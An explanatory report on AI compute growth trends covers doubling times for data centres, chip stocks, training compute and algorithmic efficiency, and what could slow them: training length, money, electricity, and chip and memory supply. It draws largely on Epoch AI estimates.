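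The computing power of the largest single data centre has recently grown faster than the supercomputer trend. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it had increased by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. For most sites, Epoch AI estimated the electrical power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and worked out how many chips that capacity could run. A few owners disclosed their chips.

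The fit uses only ten record-setting observations. To test how much errors in these observations might matter, Epoch AI randomly altered their sizes and dates a thousand times, repeating the fit each time. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, which means a doubling time of five to ten months. That range includes eight months, along with six and nine.

Progress at this scale also comes in large steps, since each new record is one building project. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. A forecaster who measured the trend during that pause would find a marked slowdown. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and the record would then have doubled every 7.4 months on average since August 2024. But the largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest training system,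 because its owner may divide it among several jobs or use most of its capacity to serve users.

### How seven months became nine

The published doubling time has changed most visibly for world capacity, from seven months in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate to nine months in its October one. Both figures measure growth in quarterly sales, and they differ mainly in the period they cover. The January figure appeared to describe the total stock of chips rather than the amount added to it, but its method notes show that Epoch AI fitted its line to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter.

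The January fit began in 2022 and so included the rush for chips that followed the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip add up to sales of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, 5.9 times as many. Sales then rose from 925,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, or doubling every 8.7 months. Growth therefore slowed around the start of 2024. The data behind the seven-month estimate already included the slower, nine-month pace, which became visible when Epoch AI started its later fit in 2024.

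A gap in the data may also have made the January doubling time slightly too short. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. It expects this to have a minimal effect on the growth rate, because these makers accounted for less than 10% of all the capacity sold up to March 2024. But they made up a quarter of sales from January to March 2024, and the fit used quarterly sales. Their appearance halfway through the series would make the fitted line steeper. Epoch AI's interval for the January figure, six to eight months, does not allow for this.

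Epoch AI sees some evidence that the pace of growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. Google's suppliers had no such lull. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its chip research, Broadcom's shipments of the processors it makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips. The January dataset has about 800,000 H100-equivalents of Google chips for the third quarter of 2025, so they also grew roughly 2.5-fold in a year.

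### Why the stock follows the additions

The claim that the world's computing power doubles every eight months presumably refers to the stock. When the growth rate of sales changes, the growth rate of the stock differs from it at first, then moves towards it.

Suppose the stock grew by a factor G in one year, and the amount added each year grows by a factor g. If the stock was 1 at the start of the year, the additions were G − 1 and the stock at the end is G. Next year's additions are g(G − 1). The stock therefore grows next year by a factor of

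1 + g(G − 1)/G.

If G is larger than g, this new factor is smaller than G and gets closer to g every year. If G equals g, the new factor is also g, so the stock and the additions grow at the same rate.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If yearly additions now grow by a factor of 2.5, the stock will grow by a factor of 2.67 in 2026, 2.56 in 2027 and 2.52 in 2028. Its doubling time will lengthen from 7.6 months in 2025 to 8.5, then 8.8, then 9.0. "Eight months or so" therefore describes the stock's doubling time well in 2025 and 2026, partly because its growth does not yet fully reflect a slowdown in sales two years earlier.

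The available data show the same drift. The combined stock of Nvidia and Google chips, the two makers that Epoch AI covered from 2022, grew by a factor of about 4.0 in the year to September 2024 and 3.3 in the year after. These totals leave out chips sold before 2022, so the first figure is a little too high. Both makers' quarterly sales had been growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Growth in the stock lags growth in sales, so a forecaster who followed only the stock could take a year or more to recognise that exponential growth had ended. If chip sales in 2026 had only matched those of 2025, for example, the stock would still have grown by two-thirds that year. Sales also run ahead of use because buyers need time to install the chips. Epoch AI assumes a delay of three months.

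Epoch AI puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so the 20 million that Satariano and colleagues gave for August 2026 in their New York Times forecast is probably a count from around the turn of the year. If so, the stock doubled about every seven months from March 2024, rather than every nine and a half as their dates imply, and it was well above 20 million by the time they published.

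### Capacity for running AI agents

All these measures of capacity count arithmetic at peak speed, but a chip that runs a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for data. For each new token, it has to fetch the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. That record gets long when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. Large models also run on several chips at once, which have to exchange results.

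In November 2026 Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations, the usual basis for H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, capacity for running agents would double every five and a half months and capacity in 8-bit operations about every nine. A single year is too short to establish a trend, and the gap may close if chipmakers have already made the easiest improvements to memory. But the standard count of operations currently understates how fast the supply of usable AI is growing, at least for work that agents do.

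### The measured rates

Premise 1 is roughly right for the world's stock of AI chips and for the leading company-owned supercomputers. Training compute has doubled considerably faster than every eight months, and single chips have improved far more slowly. The table converts published growth factors into doubling times. Ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except the one for the largest data centre, which comes from Epoch AI's simulations.

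| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, all notable models | before 2010 | about 20 months | – | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, all notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 5.5–6.4 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, top ten at release (without AlphaGo Master and Zero) | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | 5.2–6.5 | Epoch AI |
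| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.6–6.0 | Epoch AI |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 9 months | 8.4–9.5 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Leading AI supercomputers owned by companies | 2019 to early 2025 | 8.4 months | – | Pilz and colleagues |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 7 months | 5–10 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 7 months | 6–8 | Epoch AI |
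| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | – | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI chips | 2025 | 7.6 months | – | Epoch AI |
| Stock of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 10 months | – | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running agents | one year, to 2026 | 5.5 months | – | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.7 years | – | Epoch AI |
| Speed of a single chip, 16-bit | long-run trend | 2.2 years | 1.8–2.8 | Pilz and colleagues |

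## Needing less computing power for the same result

The growth rates above describe how much computing power developers have. The amount they need for a given result has been falling, because they keep finding better ways to train models. They may change a model's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, or the text it learns from.

The simplest way to measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a result and track the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. OpenAI did this for AlexNet's performance and found a 44-fold saving, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. But as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, the measured gain depends heavily on the target. New methods seem to save little if the target is easy, because developers could have reached it with old methods and slightly more compute. Old methods might need an enormous amount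 of compute to reach a hard target, so new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

### One equation for 231 models

Ho and colleagues fitted one equation to many models, so they did not have to choose a target. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 of the models themselves. For 231 models, they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on a standard text. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English that researchers have used for many years. They then kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result, which removed about 50 models.

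They started from a scaling law in which one part of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters (N) grows, and another shrinks as the amount of data (D) grows. They let both parts shrink with the year of publication (Y) as well:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and the other constants come from the fit. The values of a and b show how fast the loss falls from year to year for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

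Converting this into a saving in compute requires working out how long better methods take to reduce the loss by as much as doubling the model's size would. If α is 0.1, doubling the number of parameters cuts the first part of the loss by about 7%. If better methods achieve the same cut in 16 months, the effective number of parameters doubles every 16 months (in general, every α × ln 2 / a years). If the effective amount of data also doubles every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months, because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D and so the two growth rates add.

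Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. They tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses and gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training that turns a model into a chatbot or teaches it to reason at length.

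### Why the two versions give different ranges

The first version's range, 4.5 to 14.3 months at 95% confidence, comes from the preferred equation alone, so it depends on that equation having the right form. In the conference proceedings, Ho and colleagues' summary instead gives a range of about 2 to 22 months, based on pooled estimates from many forms of the equation. This range is wider because it includes uncertainty about which equation is right.

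The preferred equation also gave a different estimate in the proceedings, 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3 at 90% confidence), while the pooled median was 7.5. The summary still had "about eight months", even though the preferred estimate had fallen by more than a quarter. The confidence level of the wider range is also unclear, because the summary gives it as a 90% interval while the body of the paper gives almost the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as a 95% interval. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end of this range.

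Even the wider range doesn't cover every source of error. The equation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of their methods to compute. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, reviewed this objection in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He credits it to the researcher Parker Whitfill and accepts that it could be devastating. The bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

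Newer models tend to use both better methods and more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate. At the estimated rate, efficiency would have risen 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Ho and colleagues estimated each factor's share of the improvement in performance by adding the factors in different orders and averaging each one's contribution. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to growth in compute and data, and the rest to better algorithms.

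### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that could add up to a 22,000-fold gain. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. Newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning changed efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains came from better methods for adjusting the parameters and for keeping the model's internal values in a stable range, and each made training only about 1.9 times as efficient. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components at once, the modern version was only 1.3 times as efficient, although multiplying the separately measured gains gave 3.4. Even when they included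 other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at this scale.

They found much larger gains when they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design that transformers replaced. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design, it needed 26 times as much. The advantage of the transformer therefore grows with scale. (Measured on a translation task, the saving over an earlier neural network was 61-fold.)

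The savings from a second change also depend on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to increase the size of the model more than the amount of data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to this rule saves more compute as training runs get very large, nearly tenfold at the largest scale they considered.

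Together, the changes account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2 times a year, which is a doubling about every ten months. In logarithmic terms, 89% of the gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. The comparison with the earlier estimate makes the gap look slightly too small, because it spreads the 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years. Ho and colleagues gave that figure for the nine years from 2014, which implies a threefold gain each year.

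This explains how measured efficiency could rise so fast without a steady supply of important inventions. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, each time with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's advantage over someone using LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, while the advantage over someone using a standard transformer wouldn't grow at all.

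The evidence for such a large effect relies on a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the trend to about 10^23. They also note that researchers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers but not for large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The experiments show that efficiency gains can depend on scale, but the size of the effect in today's largest models is much less certain.

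### Better data

Developers also save compute by training on better text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms, because a cleaner dataset has the same effect in their equation as a method that learns more from each word.

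A 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. The experimenters chose a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for the same result 12-fold, and switching recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

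Multiplying the two savings gives a factor of 44, but changing both together produced only about a 15-fold gain over six years. Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem with their four components, so multiplying separate savings probably overestimates total progress. The combined gain works out to 1.57 times a year, or a doubling every 18 months, far slower than in the 2024 estimate. The experimenters offer several reasons, including that some improvements help only at larger scales. Better data might also matter less for large models, which can learn from text of mixed quality. But the experimenters didn't test synthetic data (text written by other models), which developers now use widely.

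### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates that include newer models are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to score models, including three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, every model uses the same methods and data, so differences in score show the effect of compute alone. On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the leading models of all developers, scores rose by 0.297 a year more than growth in compute could explain. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

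That figure depends on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold progress a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and estimates overall range from 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to ninefold if we track the models with the best methods at each date instead of those with the highest scores.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest estimate. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each score fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores with better data was about 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

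Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a result falls after some model has achieved it. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help developers achieve results that no model has achieved before. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Because distillation requires a stronger model to exist first, a forecast of when AI will first translate as well as a professional needs the rate of frontier progress. The catch-up rate helps forecast how soon other developers could match that result with less compute.

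Scher's method is also very sensitive to individual models. It gave a 30,000-fold improvement a year at one score level and only a twofold improvement at another. Ho gives an extreme example of how this happens. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

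One reader of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the forum version of Scher's post, objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. Scher left both out, and the weighted average came to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew that objection, but also pointed out that later models are more likely to reason at length before answering. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore compute that developers have moved to inference. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for growing inference compute would count that part twice.

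The table shows yearly gains and the corresponding halving times for the compute needed.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Halving time | Range of yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, pre-training only | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.5–64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to larger models | 2.2× | 10 months | – |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models on easy benchmarks | 1.6× | 18 months | 1.5–1.7× |
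| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models' benchmark scores | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmark scores | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | Best guess, all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× |

Ho made the guess in the last row, and said it might change from one day to the next. He also found it hard to explain, because tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. A more direct comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between MMLU scores and compute to estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five a year.

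Some similar estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three halving times: eight months from the 2024 estimate for pre-training, six from a guess by Dario Amodei, and seven and a half from the falling price of using finished models. The last concerns inference, so it doesn't confirm the pre-training figure, even though the two are close.

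Eight months remains a reasonable central estimate for pre-training. It is probably too long for training as a whole since reasoning models arrived, but nobody has enough data on the stages after pre-training to say by how much.

### Adding the two rates

The growth rates of training compute and efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months and efficiency every eight, then

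1/5.2 + 1/8 = 0.317 doublings a month,

and effective compute doubles about every 3.2 months. It grows 14-fold in a year, because training compute grows fivefold and efficiency 2.8-fold.

Most of the uncertainty in this result comes from how fast efficiency improves. If training compute doubles every 4.6 to 6 months, the doubling time for effective compute only varies from 2.9 to 3.4 months. But if efficiency doubles every 2 to 22 months, effective compute could double every 1.4 to 4.2 months.

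Mistaking one rate for another can change a forecast by years. Suppose a task would need 100 times as much compute as today's largest training run if it used today's methods. The table shows the wait under different assumptions.

| What the forecaster counts | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and efficiency | 3.2 months | 21 months |
| Training compute only | 5.2 months | 35 months |
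| The eight-month efficiency figure, mistaken for growth in computing power | 8 months | 53 months |
| The same mistaken figure, plus efficiency | 4 months | 27 months |
| Effective compute, plus efficiency again | 2.3 months | 15 months |

Someone who misremembers the efficiency figure as a fact about chips would expect to wait 32 months too long. If they also add efficiency, they count it twice, but their result is closer to the right answer because training compute doubles faster than every eight months. The last row shows a more dangerous kind of double counting, in which a forecaster adds efficiency to a published figure for effective compute without noticing that the figure already includes better methods. The same mistake is possible with a trend in benchmark scores, which also reflects both computing power and better methods.

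### When efficiency itself depends on compute

Adding the rates is a valid way to describe the past, whatever caused the gains. Using the sum in a forecast assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace even if the growth of training compute changed. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. By their figures, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows roughly as the cube root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that advantage grows by about 70% a year, but if compute only doubles each year, it grows by about 26%. A forecaster who allowed for a slowdown in compute but kept the doubling time for efficiency at eight months would then overestimate the growth of effective compute.

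Researchers also need compute to discover better methods. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Developers therefore have to run large experiments to find out which work, and a shortage of chips could slow that search even if the methods they found worked equally well at every scale.

Some recent evidence suggests that efficiency doesn't depend on compute alone. Ho observes that AI systems improved over the year before his 2026 review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But progress from data could also reach a limit. The datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

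## What keeps the doubling going and what could slow it

Premise 2 of the forecast is that the doubling will continue. Moore's law describes an observed trend in which chips kept improving, so a customer with a constant budget got more transistors every two years. Training compute also grows when a developer uses more chips, which depends on its budget, or trains for longer, which depends on its schedule. The other two factors are the speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved.

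### What the growth consists of

Epoch AI measured how fast these factors had grown since 2018 among the models with the most training compute. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the last column shows each factor's logarithmic share of the total.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Part of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
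| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, because each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. For models where Epoch AI had all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI left out the share of peak speed that developers achieve. It had estimates for only 22 models, and they suggested an increase of about 10% a year. Increases in this share can't contribute for long anyway. If a typical run achieves 40% of peak speed, as Pilz and colleagues assume, even perfect use of the chips would multiply computing power by only 2.5.

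About three-quarters of the growth in training compute came from using more chips for longer. If developers had kept the number of chips and the training time fixed, faster chips alone would have doubled training compute every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

The growth in supercomputer speed comes equally from more chips and faster chips, each increasing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Run length doesn't affect this measure. Chip speed rose faster in leading systems than among AI chips in general, probably because the owners of these systems buy the newest models. The hardware cost of a leading system also rose, by a factor of 1.9 a year.

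A similar calculation works for the world's new computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth factor for the capacity of chips sold. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and other companies buy chips. Still, the calculation suggests that rising budgets account for more than half of the growth.

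### How long a training run can last

Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and its developer commits to the chips and methods available when the run starts. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of d years produces effective compute proportional to

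d × e^(−gd),

which is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. This agrees with Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach the limit in May 2027, though the estimate's interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is shorter if methods improve faster. The same formula gives a limit of less than five months if methods improve tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's guess for all training.

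Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit on training runs and estimates that they will reach it around 2029. The article gives a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036 in its overview, but February 2028 to November 2030 in its detailed analysis. The wider interval seems safer because only 19 models had the data needed to estimate how much compute a year-long run would have used. If developers accepted three-year runs, the date would move to 2031.

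When runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. If the number of chips grows 1.69 times a year and their speed 1.41 times, compute grows 2.4 times a year and doubles about every nine and a half months. Epoch AI's own projection for runs of a fixed length is growth of 3.2 times a year (2.3 to 4.3), which is a doubling about every seven months. Training compute has so far doubled faster than every eight months, but the eight-month claim could become roughly right.

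Such a change would matter a lot to a forecast. The task that needs 100 times as much compute as today's largest run is 35 months away if training compute keeps doubling every 5.2 months. If the doubling time lengthens to nine and a half months after the first half-year, the wait is almost five years.

### Money

The cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about the expected rate if training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. At this rate, if a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2026, its successor in 2030 would cost $150 billion.

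Cloud companies buy much of the hardware and then rent it to AI developers. Analysts' average forecast of their AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses brought in, but that cash has grown by only 23% a year. On the trend up to early 2026, the combined capital spending of the five largest would overtake their incoming cash around the third quarter of 2026.

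On Epoch AI's trend lines, Oracle had already passed that point, Amazon was reaching it in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft would reach it in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion over 12 months, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Its operating cash flow rose 30% over the same period, so the drop came entirely from higher capital spending.

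A company that runs out of free cash flow can keep building by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reported that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But further growth now depends more on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to be profitable.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines one case of computing infrastructure financed with debt. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. About $15 billion of it pays for five data centres, and the other $34.5 billion for chips designed by Google.

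An equipment company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, guarantees most of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on a $4.5 billion part that has no guarantee and is repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The lenders plan similar deals for more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028.

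This is good evidence that money was available in 2026. It is weaker evidence that it would be available in a downturn, because the guarantees come from companies that profit when AI developers buy more chips. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would find it harder to pay just as Broadcom's and Google's own AI sales suffered.

Analysts don't expect spending to keep growing at its recent rate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. If chips keep improving as they have, new capacity would grow about 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.5-fold a year after that. However, analysts raised their forecast for 2026 by half within six months, so their figures for 2029 and 2030 deserve little weight.

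### Electricity

The power that a leading AI supercomputer needs has doubled every year, from 13 megawatts (MW) for Summit in 2019 to about 300 MW for Colossus in March 2025. Computing speed grew faster than power because each watt delivered 1.34 times as much computation as the year before, according to Pilz and colleagues. With a fixed supply of power, that improvement would double a site's computing speed only about every 28 months.

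Pilz and colleagues extended the trend from Colossus and projected that the leading system would need 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in 2028 and 9 GW in 2030. So far the industry is ahead of this projection. By November 2026 the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW. That figure covers only the computing equipment, whereas the projection includes cooling and other overheads, so the lead is a little larger.

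Plans for the next two years suggest a slower pace. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by May 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI knows of, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW by then. A bigger site could still appear, since Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that its tracker covers only 44% of the world's AI computing power. But a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so its owner would have to start very soon.

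The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, and Epoch AI expect that a leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030, Modern Power Systems reported. They also expect AI's total power capacity in the United States to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by then. Pilz and colleagues' estimate for a single system in 2030 is higher, at 9 GW, which equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and is more than any existing industrial site uses. Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely main constraint, because a site of that size would need permits, grid equipment and the consent of its neighbours.

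Developers can avoid the limit on power at a single site by training one model across several sites. Google reportedly did this with Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total power it needs, but it lets a developer use grid connections that are already available.

The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects chips and memory, rather than power, to limit the growth of computing. He believes the United States can add about 20 GW a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid improvements, according to the summary *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. If all of that went to AI, the extra 45 GW in EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast would take a little over two years to build.

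### Chips and memory

A single supercomputer probably won't exhaust the supply of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system of 2030 to use about two million. They estimate that factories will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips that year, so the system would use between 1% and 27% of the output. The range is wide because they were unsure how many chips factories were making and how quickly output could grow.

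Computing power was already in short supply across the industry in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. Developers often have to order capacity before they know how much they will need, and ordering too much can wipe out their profit margin. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a developer with a fixed budget could rent almost a quarter less computing.

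Memory is scarce too. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and only three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, the standard kind. The shortage has given these companies unprecedented power over prices, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies described in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Higher memory prices would make AI systems more expensive even if the chips kept improving.

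A shortage can be read as a sign of slowing or of continued growth. In the short run, companies can't buy what factories haven't made. Over several years, high prices and unmet demand give manufacturers a reason to expand, and it would be more worrying for the trend if those disappeared. The immediate effect on training may come from competition with users, since a developer short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and training the next model. *AI scaling* reports Epoch AI's May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

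### The largest run's share of the world's chips

Even without a shortage, the published trends can't all continue indefinitely. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of what the world's chips could compute in a year doubles annually. A share of 2% now would reach 100% in log₂(50) years, or about 5.6.

This calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant. The 2.5-fold rate describes chip sales, and the installed stock is still growing slightly faster, which would push the date back a little. The starting share of 2% is only an assumption, and a rough check gives a lower figure. The world had around 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, which could have performed about 1.3 × 10^29 operations in a year at 40% of their peak speed. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 0.4% of that. Starting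 from 0.4%, the share would take eight years to reach 100%, in 2033.

The trend would have to break well before then, because no developer has all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and it needed that capacity for research and users as well as for training. A single run that took 10% of the world's yearly capacity would have left OpenAI with very little for anything else. Projected from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 10% in early 2030, or about a year earlier if the projection starts from 2% in late 2026.

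Leading developers can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic's may have grown even faster. Together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. If their combined share is 20% and they keep quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

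After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. Spending might already be $1 trillion a year by 2027, so Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### Can it last until 2030?

In 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute* argued that the 3.4-month doubling time reported by OpenAI was unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. That rate did not last, but training compute still grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster who expected either the 3.4-month rate to continue or growth to stop would have been seriously wrong.

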